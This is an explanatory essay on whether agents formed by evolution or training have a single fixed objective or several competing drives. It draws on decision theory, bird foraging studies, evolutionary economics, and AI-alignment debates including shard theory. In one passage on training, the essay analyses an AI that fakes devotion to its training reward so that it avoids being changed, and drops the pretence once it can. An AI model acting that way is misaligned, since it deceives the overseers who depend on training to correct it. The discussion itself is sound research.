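# Whether agents that learn among other agents end up with one objective or competing drives

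## What it means for an agent to have one objective or many drives

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses between options, such as an animal, a person or a trained computer program. Researchers disagree about what kind of agent emerges when evolution or training takes place among other agents. Some expect an agent with one fixed goal behind everything it does, while others expect one with several drives that compete for control of its behaviour. A drive is a motivational process that pushes the agent towards one kind of result.

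The gray jay, a North American bird that hides food for later, must eat and avoid hawks while living among rivals that steal its stores. *Social Hoarding and a Load Size-Distance Relationship in Gray Jays* (Waite, 1992) starts from a model in which hoarders maximise a single quantity, the rate at which they store food that survives theft by competitors. Another observer might describe the same bird as driven by both hunger and fear, with hunger winning on some mornings and fear on others. Both descriptions can fit the same flights, so we need some formal tools to say where they differ.

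### Utility functions and the four axioms

Suppose a jay can feed in a clearing, at the forest edge or in a thicket, and each place has an invented score for food and another for safety.

| Place | Food | Safety | Total if food counts triple | Total if safety counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 8 | 2 | 26 | 14 |
| Edge | 6 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Thicket | 2 | 8 | 14 | 26 |

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, such that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected number. "Expected" matters once luck comes in. To get the expected utility of a gamble, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

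EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The jay for which food counts triple prefers the clearing, with a utility of 26, to the edge, with a utility of 24. If a hawk will drive it out of the clearing with nothing (utility 0) one time in four, the clearing's expected utility falls to 0.75 × 26 = 19.5, and the jay should feed at the edge.

The standard reason for thinking that a creature's choices follow such a rule is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It derives the numbers from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the theorem's four conditions, or axioms.

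Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options or to count them as equally good. Transitivity requires that if the clearing is at least as good as the edge, and the edge at least as good as the thicket, then the clearing is at least as good as the thicket. An agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that ends where it began, which economists call a money pump. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst options be as good as the middle one. For the food-loving jay, that gamble gives five chances in six of the clearing and one of the thicket, since 5/6 × 26 + 1/6 × 14 = 24. Independence requires that adding the same possible outcome to both options, with the same probability, not change which one the agent prefers. If the jay prefers the clearing to the edge, it should still prefer a half chance of the clearing to a half chance of the edge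 when a storm would keep it at home the other half of the time.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so the five-in-six gamble measures how far up the scale the edge lies.

Each of the axioms can be disputed. Philosophers most readily doubt completeness. The Encyclopedia's example is a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, which a sensible judge may be unable to rank. If a preference is nothing more than a choice, though, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. People also violate independence in a well-known pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of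 $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each side, and no utility function over sums of money fits both choices. These choices involve no other agents, so an agent can violate the axioms without having rivals.

### When two drives make one utility function

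A single-objective agent, as the term is used here, is one whose choices across all situations follow one fixed utility function. Writers on AI forums call it a "wrapper-mind" because the one goal sits around all the agent's skills and determines which ones it uses. Inner conflict alone is not evidence that an agent lacks a single objective. The jay for which food always counts triple has one utility function, even though hunger and fear pull it in different directions. Its fixed weights settle every conflict by the same rule, so anyone who knows them can predict what the bird will do at a fourth feeding place.

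If safety instead has a veto, the jay refuses any option with any chance of a safety score below 3 and otherwise chooses the most food. It then ranks the edge first, the thicket second and the clearing last. Continuity requires some gamble between the edge and the clearing to be exactly as good as the thicket, but no such gamble exists. Any chance of the clearing makes the gamble worse than the thicket, and without that chance the gamble is just the edge, which the jay prefers to the thicket. The jay therefore has a definite policy but no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. If each drive can veto any move, the jay stays where it already is, and its preferences are incomplete.

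What looks like an absolute veto on risk may often be a steep function of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say they would never risk death for $10 will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Similarly, a jay that refused every chance of meeting a hawk would starve. *Dining in danger* applies Gilliam's rule, an ecological formula, to fish. The rule divides net energy gain by mortality and treats the result as a stand-in for fitness, the expected reproductive success of a type. Because the rule is a ratio, the value of an extra mouthful depends on how dangerous the water is. When a fish would lose energy whatever it did, the model switches to having it ignore predators and just slow the loss. An observer would conclude that the fish's priorities kept changing, even though the modeller had written one fixed rule.

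The hardest case involves other agents. Suppose the jay feeds in the clearing when alone but retreats to the thicket when a rival is watching. Either of two explanations could account for the retreat. The weights may change, so that food counts triple when the jay is alone and safety counts triple when it is watched. Or the weights may stay the same while the jay's forecast changes. If it expects the rival to steal three quarters of any food in the clearing or at the edge, the food scores there drop to 2 and 1.5. With food still counting triple, the totals are 8 for the clearing, 10.5 for the edge and 14 for the thicket, so the jay chooses the thicket.

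Putting the rival behind glass, where it can see but cannot steal, would test whether the jay's weights are fixed or depend on its audience. Once the jay had learned that the rival could not steal, it would go back to the clearing if its weights were fixed, but stay in the thicket if they depended on its audience. Staying would mean that it ranked the same food at the same risk differently according to who was looking. The statistician Leonard Savage, who extended the theory in 1954 to agents that must form their own beliefs about the odds, ruled out this kind of change in ranking. One of his axioms, which the Encyclopedia calls State Neutrality, holds that learning which state the world is in does not change the ranking of outcomes.

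Other agents can therefore greatly change an agent's behaviour, or even reverse it, without changing its objective. *Neural encoding of perceived patch value during competitive and hazardous virtual foraging* explains that competitors make a feeding place worse when there are no predators, but that when predators are hunting, a crowd lowers each animal's chance of being the one caught. An animal with one fixed aim would avoid others in the first setting and seek them out in the second.

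Experiments on real jays have not yet included the glass. In *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, California scrub-jays and Eurasian jays could hide 50 pieces of each of two foods in sight of another bird that had just eaten one particular food. As the title indicates, the observer's appetite affected how they protected their stores. A study of seven Eurasian jays, *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, found no statistically significant difference between its two feeding conditions in the share of food that the birds hid out of the observer's view (P = 0.21). A study of seven birds could easily miss a modest effect. But even a large and reliable effect would not show whether the observer had changed the jay's priorities or only its estimate of what would be stolen.

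The same ambiguity appears even without rivals. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* re-examines an experiment in which two groups of gray jays made 25 choices each. One group chose between one raisin and three at the same depth in a tube, and the other chose between two options of one raisin each. Both groups then faced the same new choice between one raisin 0.3 m into a tube and three raisins 0.7 m in, with depth representing danger. The second group chose the deeper raisins more often. The experimenters took this as a bias, since earlier options should not affect a later preference. However, the first group had by then collected about 62 raisins and the second about 25, and if each extra raisin is worth less than the last, the birds with fewer raisins had more to gain from the risk. One unchanging function could therefore produce both patterns.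 This is only a possible explanation, because it implies that birds with fuller stores grow more cautious, and gray jays have been known to do the opposite.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The last few paragraphs repeatedly made a seemingly inconsistent choice consistent by describing the situation in more detail. If nothing limits what the description can include, this method works for any choice, and the claim that an agent has one utility function becomes meaningless.

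*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences run in a circle, but he has a reason for them. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. Splitting "home" into "home as a coward" and "home, but no coward" removes the circle. Filipović compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but has circular preferences among Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen shares. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" removes Herb's circle too. The method therefore makes both men consistent, even though Maurice's preferences seem sensible and Herb's do not.

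Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged the use of the coherence argument to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals. The coherence argument holds that an agent without consistent preferences wastes resources or can be exploited. Shah pointed out that if outcomes are described as whole histories of the world, including everything the agent observed and did, a utility function can assign 1 whenever the agent does what it would in fact have done after a given history, and 0 otherwise. Every agent perfectly maximises its own version of this function, even a robot that twitches without purpose. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the result as showing that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. A reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts his argument as technically sound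 but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah's point is correct but limited. It means that an agent whose choices maximise some utility function does not necessarily have one goal. To infer that it does, we also need to restrict which utility functions count.

Broome himself counted two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, as he thought cowardice does. Filipović objects that this test quickly becomes circular. Suppose Maurice would feel silly watching a mountain documentary at home after turning down a trip to the mountains. To decide whether the silliness matters, one must already know whether he may rationally treat that evening as different from the same evening without the refusal. Filipović would rather give up the finer descriptions and accept that requirements such as transitivity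 hold only in some domains. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that the difficulty arises earlier, because standard decision theory starts from a description assumed to capture what matters to the agent and so can't be used to judge that description.

These philosophers want to know which preferences are rational. To decide whether a jay or a trained program has one objective, it is enough to test whether a utility function predicts its behaviour. A useful utility function is short. With 100 possible outcomes, for example, 100 numbers determine the agent's choice between any two of them, which covers 4,950 pairs, and between any gambles over them. The jay's function needs only one rule with two weights. By contrast, a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does is as long as the complete record of its behaviour and predicts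 nothing beyond that record. The test is to fit the function to some of the agent's choices and see whether it predicts choices in a new kind of situation, such as the rival behind glass. If it does, the agent has one objective in a meaningful sense. If each new setting needs a new set of weights, the agent is better described as having several drives.

Defining the function over outcomes, such as food eaten and injuries suffered, also helps, but this matters less than keeping the function short, because some agents care how a result comes about. The rule "never take food from a sibling's store" concerns what the bird does as well as where the food ends up, and it is still short enough to be predictive. The drawback of this approach is that whether an agent has one objective becomes a matter of degree. One function might predict nineteen choices in twenty, and whether to count that agent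 as having one objective is partly a matter of taste.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Predicting an agent's behaviour well doesn't settle how the agent chooses. The theorem shows that someone can represent the agent as a maximiser, even if the agent calculates nothing. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, says that rational decision makers "merely act as if they maximize" and need not have the concept of expected utility. A jay could come close to Waite's maximum with a crude habit, such as never hiding two raisins near each other.

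Conversely, a chess program that computes the value of each move is a maximiser by mechanism, but if its estimates are bad, it will play as though it had no consistent aim. A brain in which separate circuits for hunger and fear suppress each other could make exactly the same choices as the jay with fixed weights, if the balance between the circuits never shifted. Theorists who speak of subagents, meaning parts of an agent that can themselves be described as having preferences and acting on them, are usually making a claim about mechanism. Behaviour alone rarely settles that claim, though it can make it more or less plausible. Evidence about behaviour and evidence about mechanism matter most when they support different predictions, because an agent that merely acts as if it had one objective in familiar surroundings may stop doing so in unfamiliar ones.

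### Number, permanence and match

Arguments about this subject often confuse three questions: how many objectives an agent has, whether they stay the same, and whether they match whatever shaped the agent. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. A jay might care only about the size of its food store all its life, and keep hiding raisins when it would leave more offspring by guarding its nest. It would have one permanent objective that matches fitness poorly. A person who lives only to serve God, then loses the faith and lives only for mathematics, has one objective at a time, but it changes. An animal with several drives and no common scale for comparing them might reproduce very well in the forest where it evolved.

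Neither changes in people's values over a lifetime nor their use of contraception shows that they have many values at any one moment. A single-objective agent must have one utility function that stays fixed, but the function can come from any source.

Whether an agent wants what it was selected or trained for depends on the process that shaped it. Evolution works over generations, and natural selection favours types with higher fitness whatever the individual organism wants. A jay doesn't need a concept of descendants, because liking fat and fearing hawks is enough. Learning from reward works within one life or one training run. Reward is a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour, and it need not be what the trained agent wants. A jay that has found a raisin every time it visited a blue tube may now want raisins, a full store, or visits to blue tubes. It would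 have earned the same reward during training with any of these wants, and its behaviour would reveal the difference only when the tube was empty or the raisins were somewhere else. Shard theory starts from this gap between reward and what the agent wants, and holds that reward builds many decision influences ("shards") tied to particular situations.

Social learning means learning from the behaviour, approval or teaching of others. A young jay that copies its elders may acquire their fear of a clearing years after the hawk that caused it has died. No single number has to govern this process. What the learner picks up depends on whom it watches and what they were trying to achieve, and their aims may not align with the learner's fitness or with any reward it has received.

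## The case that selection and training produce one objective

The view that evolution or training produces single-objective agents needs an explanation of what eliminates the other kinds, and its defenders offer three. Rivals may exploit agents with inconsistent preferences until few are left. Natural selection may favour animals that weigh all their needs on one scale, because they waste less. And training may keep correcting an agent until it pursues only what the training rewards.

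### Rivals that exploit inconsistent preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that it owns A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and one cent. The agent prefers C, so it accepts. The trader then offers B for C and a cent, and finally A for B and a cent. The agent accepts these trades too, which leaves it with A again and three cents poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will accept the same trades again. The exact price is arbitrary, since an agent that prefers one thing to another should pay some small amount to get it.

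So far this is a coherence argument, which shows only that the agent loses something. It becomes a selection argument if the losses reduce the number of offspring and the offspring inherit the preferences. Suppose two types start in equal numbers and the exploitable type leaves 3% fewer offspring each generation. After one generation there are 97 exploitable animals for every 100 of the other type. After 100 generations there are about 5, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.048. This happens even if none of the animals understands the axioms.

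Other agents are usually the ones who exploit circular preferences. A solitary jay with circular preferences among three feeding places could waste energy flying round them, but only if the places happened to become available in the right order. A trader can search for that order and repeat it. This is the best reason to think that living among other agents favours consistency more than living alone does.

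Many animals exploit the simple rules that other animals follow. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, describes predators that copy the mating flashes of fireflies and eat the ones that approach, and beetles that get food from ants by imitating the ants' signals. Neither case is a money pump. A firefly that flies towards a false flash may have consistent preferences. It wants a mate and is wrong about where to find one, so it needs better detection. Reed-warblers, which cuckoos trick into raising their young, judge an egg by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. These examples show that other agents put pressure on an animal's beliefs, but they are much weaker evidence about its preferences.

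The main objection to the exploitation argument is that the pressure applies only to trades that someone actually offers. If a trader finds the cycle in one generation out of ten, the exploitable type still has 74 members for every 100 of its rival after 100 generations. Consistency may also slow growth. If it requires extra brain tissue that lowers growth by 1% in every generation, the exploitable type outgrows its rival when traders appear in fewer than about a third of generations.

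There are simpler defences too. An agent that remembers paying to give up A can refuse to pay to get it back, so it stops at B, two cents poorer. It could also stop dealing with that trader. Selection against exploitation may therefore produce a good memory or a suspicious temperament and leave the circular preferences as they were. A defender can answer that a large population of inventive rivals will eventually try nearly every trade, and that an agent will run out of special-purpose defences before its rivals run out of new trades. That seems right for some limiting case, but how close any real population comes to it is an empirical question.

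### Why evolution might give individuals a utility function

Selection could in principle build in the right actions, such as "at dusk, fly to the forest edge", without giving an animal preferences. The economist Arthur Robson has spent decades asking why selection often produces preferences instead. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) compares evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows what is happening from day to day, and the owner sets the terms that steer the manager towards profit. Similarly, an animal can see which bush has fruit this week. It can't learn in one lifetime how a balanced diet affects the number of its descendants, but selection has in effect already tested this over many generations of its ancestors.

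Their model makes the division of labour exact. An individual chooses which food to look for and where. It spends a share πᵢ of its time on food i, and p is its chance of finding a unit of that food at the place it has chosen. Its rate of producing offspring is then

λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …)

where λ rises with the intake of each food. If the chances have stayed the same for many generations, selection can fix the best places and time shares directly. If they change too quickly for that, but the individual can observe them, one way to reach the best result is to build λ into the individual as its utility function and leave the choices to it.

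Suppose a jay needs both berries and insects, so that λ is the product of the two intakes. The west wood yields berries at a rate of 0.6 and insects at 0.2, and the east wood yields berries at 0.3 and insects at 0.5. The jay does best by spending half its time gathering berries in the west and half gathering insects in the east, which makes λ = 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. If the two woods then swap yields, a jay with a built-in instruction to keep gathering each food in the same wood gets 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, a fifth of what it had. If the jay instead has λ as its utility function and can see the change, it switches woods and keeps 0.075.

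Selection acts on number of offspring, but Robson and Robalino argue that the utility function is about food because an individual has too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has these odds reversed. An individual that tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more, and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on A only two times in three. A type born preferring A always chooses it and averages 5/3 offspring. The type that experiments averages 14/9 once it has committed, about 7% fewer. At that rate, the ratio of experimenters to the other type would fall to roughly a thousandth of its starting value in 100 generations. If the argument is right, creatures will want food and sex for their own sake, so their objective can differ from fitness.

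Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers a bandit problem, in which someone must choose repeatedly between options with unknown odds, like a gambler facing several slot machines. He finds that a utility function based on expected offspring, combined with a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities, leads to the evolutionary optimum. Conversely, he proves that any rule that is optimal for every possible set of odds must have that same utility function implicit in its choices.

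The converse is the closest result in this literature to a proof that selection produces one objective, but two of its conditions limit what follows from it. The function need only be implicit in behaviour, so the animal's brain could still contain many separate mechanisms. The rule also has to be optimal for every set of odds, whereas selection acts on a lineage only through the odds its ancestors met. The same gap weakens the money pump. The slot machines also don't respond to the gambler, so the result doesn't depend on other agents being present.

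Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, takes the rest of the population into account in asking which attitude to risk natural selection favours. In a fixed environment, the type with the most expected offspring wins, so selection favours maximising expected utility. That conclusion doesn't follow when individuals share risks. Suppose each member of an asexual species leaves either one offspring or three, with equal probability. If their outcomes are independent, the population doubles every generation. If a drought affects them all, the population triples in good generations and stays the same size in bad ones, so it grows by an average factor of √3, or about 1.73, per generation. A type that always leaves 1.8 offspring would lose to the first population and overtake the second, even though each individual faces the same odds in both.

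Selection can even favour an option that looks worse, such as a private gamble on 1 or 2.9 offspring (average 1.95) over a shared gamble on 1 or 3. No utility function over the individual's own offspring produces that choice. A function that also covered how everyone else was doing might, and Robson and Robalino suggest that selection may favour such interdependent preferences. This can happen even if the others do nothing to the individual, as long as the same weather affects them all.

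The result depends on the model's assumptions. Robson and Robalino report that it disappears in a continuous-time model by Robatto and Szentes in which birth and death rates don't depend on age, but generally returns when those rates vary with age. They also describe experiments by Oprea and Robalino in which people treated shared and private risks differently even when the risk was shared only among the people in the laboratory.

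Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's evolutionary stories leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different if one takes those ideas seriously. He discusses specialised mental modules and quick rules of thumb. Robson and Robalino also give up some of the permanence that a single objective requires. They think utility exists as measurable activity in the brain, and because neurons are noisy, they expect the brain to keep readjusting its utility scale to recent experience. As a result, people get used to being richer and want more. Such an agent may have a single scale of value at every moment, but that scale changes with experience.

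### One scale of value or a ranking of drives

Robson's model assumes that the animal can combine everything it needs into one number. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), the philosopher David Spurrett tries to explain why brains would evolve to do this. He defines a preference as a state of the nervous system, not necessarily conscious, that represents how much an available action is worth in the circumstances. He starts from the point that actions differ in many ways at once. Drinking at one pool may be safe but slow, while eating at another site brings a risk of attack and a chance to meet a mate. An animal that attaches a value to each action can compare them and get more of what it needs with less time and risk.

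The scale has to be more abstract than any one resource, because what is scarce keeps changing. Calories may be the limit on one day and water on the next, and Spurrett remarks that people who aren't poor are usually shorter of time than of money when they buy groceries. His evidence includes studies of rats and monkeys. Rats made orderly trade-offs between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, even when the experimenters bundled the two together, and they did so without company. In monkeys choosing where to look, the activity of neurons that control eye movements rose and fell with the reward expected from each direction. One group of monkeys was playing a strategic game for water at the time, and a later study found neurons of this kind that responded to the value of social rewards as well as drinks.

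The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that most animals need nothing so elaborate. In Spurrett's account of Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), predators, prey and parasites have reasons to mislead an animal, so it gains from combining many cues into something like a belief. The parts of its own body share a common fate and have no reason to deceive each other, so internal signals such as thirst should be reliable. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by having preferences about drinks when it already feels thirsty. If two drives clash, a built-in ranking can decide between them. For example, sea slugs will eat almost anything, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that shuts off feeding, so they avoid eating their own eggs without having to compare values.

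If Sterelny is right, living among other agents makes beliefs more sophisticated but changes drives little. Social life would then not produce a single objective, at least in most species.

Spurrett replies that an honest signal can still be hard to interpret. Artificial sweetener triggers receptors meant to detect digestible sugar. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about 8 to 1 on a person's nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks, so the brain has to process their signals to work out how cold the face is. He also doubts that an animal's body is entirely free of internal conflict, because its genes don't have exactly the same interests and other organisms live inside it.

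I think his better point is that even perfect signals don't determine what an animal should do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and each option has its own drawbacks.

A strict ranking also wastes opportunities, as Spurrett points out. If any amount of water comes before any amount of food, the animal will walk past a carcass to reach a few drops. Animals that switch between modes, such as foraging and defending territory, still have to choose within each mode and decide when to leave it.

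Sterelny and Spurrett disagree less than they first appear to. Sterelny allows that preferences help when an animal has many possible behaviours or meets needs that its ancestors never had. He thinks that humans and their close extinct relatives certainly developed preferences, though probably never completely. Spurrett accepts that a ranking of drives is often good enough, and adds that a drive whose strength varies with need and opportunity already does much of what he expects a preference to do. Schulz (2013), in *The benefits of rule following*, instead distinguishes organisms that react by reflex from those that consult an explicit representation of what to do, and finds that Sterelny's account doesn't fully explain when selection favours the second kind.

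Spurrett also acknowledges that no real animal matches his ideal. Brains record values relative to a shifting baseline, so adding a poor third option can change how two better ones compare. They save effort by first choosing between broad categories, such as foraging or resting, without comparing everything inside them. Different brain processes may keep their own rough copies of the same values, and these copies may not match. As a result, an animal may rank foods very finely yet use a crude threshold to switch from feeding to flight. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and question the usual assumption in models of decision-making that human choice rests on a common currency of value.

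Efficiency is therefore a good reason to expect common scales in the parts of an animal's life where trade-offs are frequent and mistakes do serious harm, but a weaker reason to expect one scale for everything. A common scale also doesn't guarantee a fixed objective, because the values on it could depend on the setting in ways that no single function captures.

### Training that corrects every other goal

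Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, defends the idea of the wrapper-mind with an argument about training. The argument covers any process that improves an agent in small steps according to a fixed measure, which Ruthenis calls R. Evolution is one such process. Another is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's internal numbers in the direction that would have improved its recent results.

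Ruthenis first observes that each correction tends to leave less for the next one to correct, so training moves towards agents that already act as the next correction would make them act. In a narrow setting, many kinds of agent fit that description. A calculator does arithmetic without goals, and an agent that runs on habits can do well and act faster than one that works out consequences. Ruthenis accepts this and agrees that shard theory describes a real stage in how agents come to have values.

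Now suppose the agent moves between many complex settings, some of them entirely new. A habit serves R only in settings where the two happen to coincide, and eventually the agent will meet one where they don't. Ruthenis gives the example of a program that was trained to find cheese in mazes but learned to pursue something that had merely accompanied the cheese. In more varied mazes that substitute would fail, and training would correct the program until it pursued only cheese. The agent's memory is also too limited to store a habit for every setting, so it needs some part that produces new habits on the spot. Ruthenis holds that this part must aim at R and be able to overrule the old habits.

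The last step is meant to show why R would displace every other drive. In some episodes the agent will have few resources or poor odds. An agent that also likes collecting shiny stones will occasionally fail such an episode because it stopped to pick one up, and training will weaken that liking in proportion to the damage. After enough such episodes, the agent pursues only R. Ruthenis presents this as a tendency and doesn't expect it to produce pure wrapper-minds. On this account, the process stopped halfway in humans.

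Critics replied that an agent can escape correction without pursuing R. Many training methods scale each correction to the gap between the reward an agent receives and the reward expected. For example, an agent might face two doors, with a reward of 6 behind the left one and 10 behind the right. If it has only ever gone left, it gets the expected 6, so the gap is zero and it keeps the worse habit because it has stopped exploring. Designers can force an agent to try the other door now and then, which works well with two doors but much less well when the better result requires a long sequence of unfamiliar moves.

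An agent might also want something correlated with R, understand that it is in training, and earn high reward so that training doesn't change it. Ruthenis answers that such an agent acts as an R-pursuer in every situation training covers, and that more varied training leaves fewer situations where it would act differently. The critics don't find this reassuring, because the agent would stop pretending as soon as it could. However, the case changes little about the number of objectives, since an agent that fakes devotion to R for the sake of something else still has one fixed objective, though not the one it was trained for.

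Other replies do threaten the prediction of a single objective. One is that a collection of habits that wins every training game also receives no corrections, so it is just as stable as a wrapper-mind. Ruthenis responds that such a collection must either behave exactly like an R-pursuer or do worse somewhere, and that if it does worse, training will improve it as long as a series of small improvements leads in that direction. Such a series may not exist. A mutation that made people plan everything around their number of descendants might well have spread, but perhaps no small genetic change produces it. The critics also see no reason why the part that invents new habits has to be in charge. Competing drives could use it in unfamiliar situations, keep the habits it produced, and continue to compete.

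Critics also object that the argument is close to circular. If any agent with several drives can be explained by saying its training wasn't varied enough, no observation could count against the claim. Ruthenis's appeal to memory helps because it gives a way to define "varied enough" without referring to the result. Researchers could train agents of a fixed size in more and more settings and check whether a single goal begins to carry over to new ones. The argument doesn't require those settings to contain other agents, although opponents that adapt would supply many new ones.

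### Why a goal should stay fixed

Most of these arguments concern whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another at a given time. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why those preferences should also stay the same over time. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across most tasks.) The post takes no position on whether an AGI would have consistent preferences. It disputes the idea that a single top-level goal would determine which abilities the system uses, while nothing the system learns or works out could change that goal.

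In that picture, the top goal explains little of what the agent can do. An AI that wants paperclips and plays excellent chess wins because of its chess routine, since wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose moves. Planning and reasoning can also serve many different aims. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a fixed top goal, and their goals change over the years, often with their approval. Some people, for example, have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they care about.

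A familiar answer is that an agent with a goal will protect it, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve it. nostalgebraist agrees, but points out that this describes an agent that already has a fixed goal structure and doesn't explain how that structure would arise.

The money pump offers a partial explanation. Suppose a jay prefers the clearing every morning and the thicket every evening, for no reason connected with its needs. A trader who knows this can charge it a cent for each swap, or 730 cents a year. Someone who gives up meat once, out of a new concern for animals, pays for at most one change. Exploitation therefore selects against goals that switch back and forth predictably, but has little effect on goals that develop slowly. Ruthenis's argument has a similar limit, because training can hold a goal in place while the corrections continue, but once they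 stop, only the agent's own efforts would keep the goal from drifting.

The best human candidate for a fixed goal is keeping the body alive and well. Hunger, cold and pain guide people throughout their lives, and few can be talked out of responding to them. Yet some people starve themselves to death for a cause, so other goals can override even this one. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* argues that if there were a general pull towards fixed goals, humans would be strategic by nature, and they are not. The commenter also says that what AI systems learn has always depended heavily on their training data. Another reply to the post argues that a learning system is more likely to have a spread of possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and shifts as the system meets new situations.

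## The case that learning from reward produces many context-bound drives

Shard theory tries to explain why learning would leave an agent with many goals that depend on its situation. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, proposed it in 2022, mainly to explain how people come to value things. A shard is an influence on decisions that is tied to particular situations. They think one simple process builds shards as different as a taste for juice, loyalty to friends and obedience to authority, and that a similar process may shape AI systems that learn from reward.

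### How reward builds a drive

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who drinks from a pouch of apple juice. The sugar sets off a reward circuit she was born with. The reward strengthens whatever brain activity led up to the sip, so she is more likely to reach for a pouch the next time she sees one.

A toy version shows why the new tendency depends on context. Suppose each cue that the baby perceives has a weight, and the weights of the cues present add up to a total z. She reaches out with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). After she reaches and gets reward r where she expected b, the weight of cue i changes by

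Δwᵢ = α(r − b)(1 − p)xᵢ

Here α is the step size, and xᵢ is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is not. The rule is a simple case of policy gradients, a standard family of training methods.

Let all the weights start at 0, so she reaches out half the time, and let α = 1, r = 2 and b = 0. She reaches for a pouch in the kitchen, and the weights for "pouch" and "kitchen" both rise to 1. She will now reach 88% of the time when she sees a pouch in the kitchen and 73% of the time when she sees one in the garden. In the garden without a pouch she stays at 50%, because the update doesn't change the weights of absent cues. The kitchen's weight rose even though the kitchen didn't contribute to the reward. If she later reaches out in an empty kitchen and gets less than she expected, r − b is negative and the kitchen's weight falls.

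Pope and Turner don't claim that the brain uses this formula. Their argument assumes only that reward strengthens the computations that led up to it and that these computations run again when similar inputs return.

The baby gains foresight from a second kind of learning, in which her brain builds a model of the room by constantly predicting what she will see and feel next. One day she happens to turn round, sees a pouch and drinks from it. The reward strengthens both the turn and the grab in situations where her model places juice behind her. *Shard theory is it true for humans* describes the resulting skills as grabbing at the pouch, moving around to find it and modelling where it might be. After enough repetitions, what began as a set of reflexes can guide her plans.

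Social drives could grow in the same way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

Deference to people who look like doctors would be a similar case. Suppose a sick child does what a woman in a white coat tells her, then feels better and hears her father praise her. Relief is a reward, and praise may be one too. The resulting updates make her more likely to obey when she sees a white coat or a stethoscope, or smells a clinic. As an adult, she may obey an actor in a white coat more readily than a doctor who isn't wearing one.

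Someone who cared only about her health might obey the actor too, since a white coat is usually good evidence of medical training. We could distinguish the two explanations by telling her that he is an actor. She should stop deferring if she did it only for her health, but she should still feel some urge to defer if past reward built a habit of deferring to white coats. Pope and Turner mention a similar case, where people hesitate to drink from a cup labelled "poison" even though they put the label there themselves.

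The core theory doesn't depend on the presence of other agents. People such as a doctor, a father or a friend supply cues and rewards, but so do objects such as a pouch of juice. Other agents affect which drives a learner acquires and probably add many, but a learner alone in a maze should also acquire several. One critic argued that people learn to cooperate because they live in a society whose feedback they have to follow, so a much more powerful being might not learn to cooperate. A defender replied that the balance of power matters only by affecting the rewards that feedback triggers in the learner's brain.

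### How drives compete for control

Different shards can favour different actions. Shard theorists say that shards "bid" for plans, meaning that each shard raises or lowers the chance that the agent carries out a given plan. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes a version for artificial networks in which each shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and the network converts the total scores into probabilities.

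Suppose the juice shard adds 2 to the score for turning towards the juice, and another shard adds 1.5 to the score for approaching a friendly adult. The child then turns to the juice about 62% of the time. If she kept switching between the two, she would get neither, so learning should gradually weaken the habit of changing course halfway without removing either drive.

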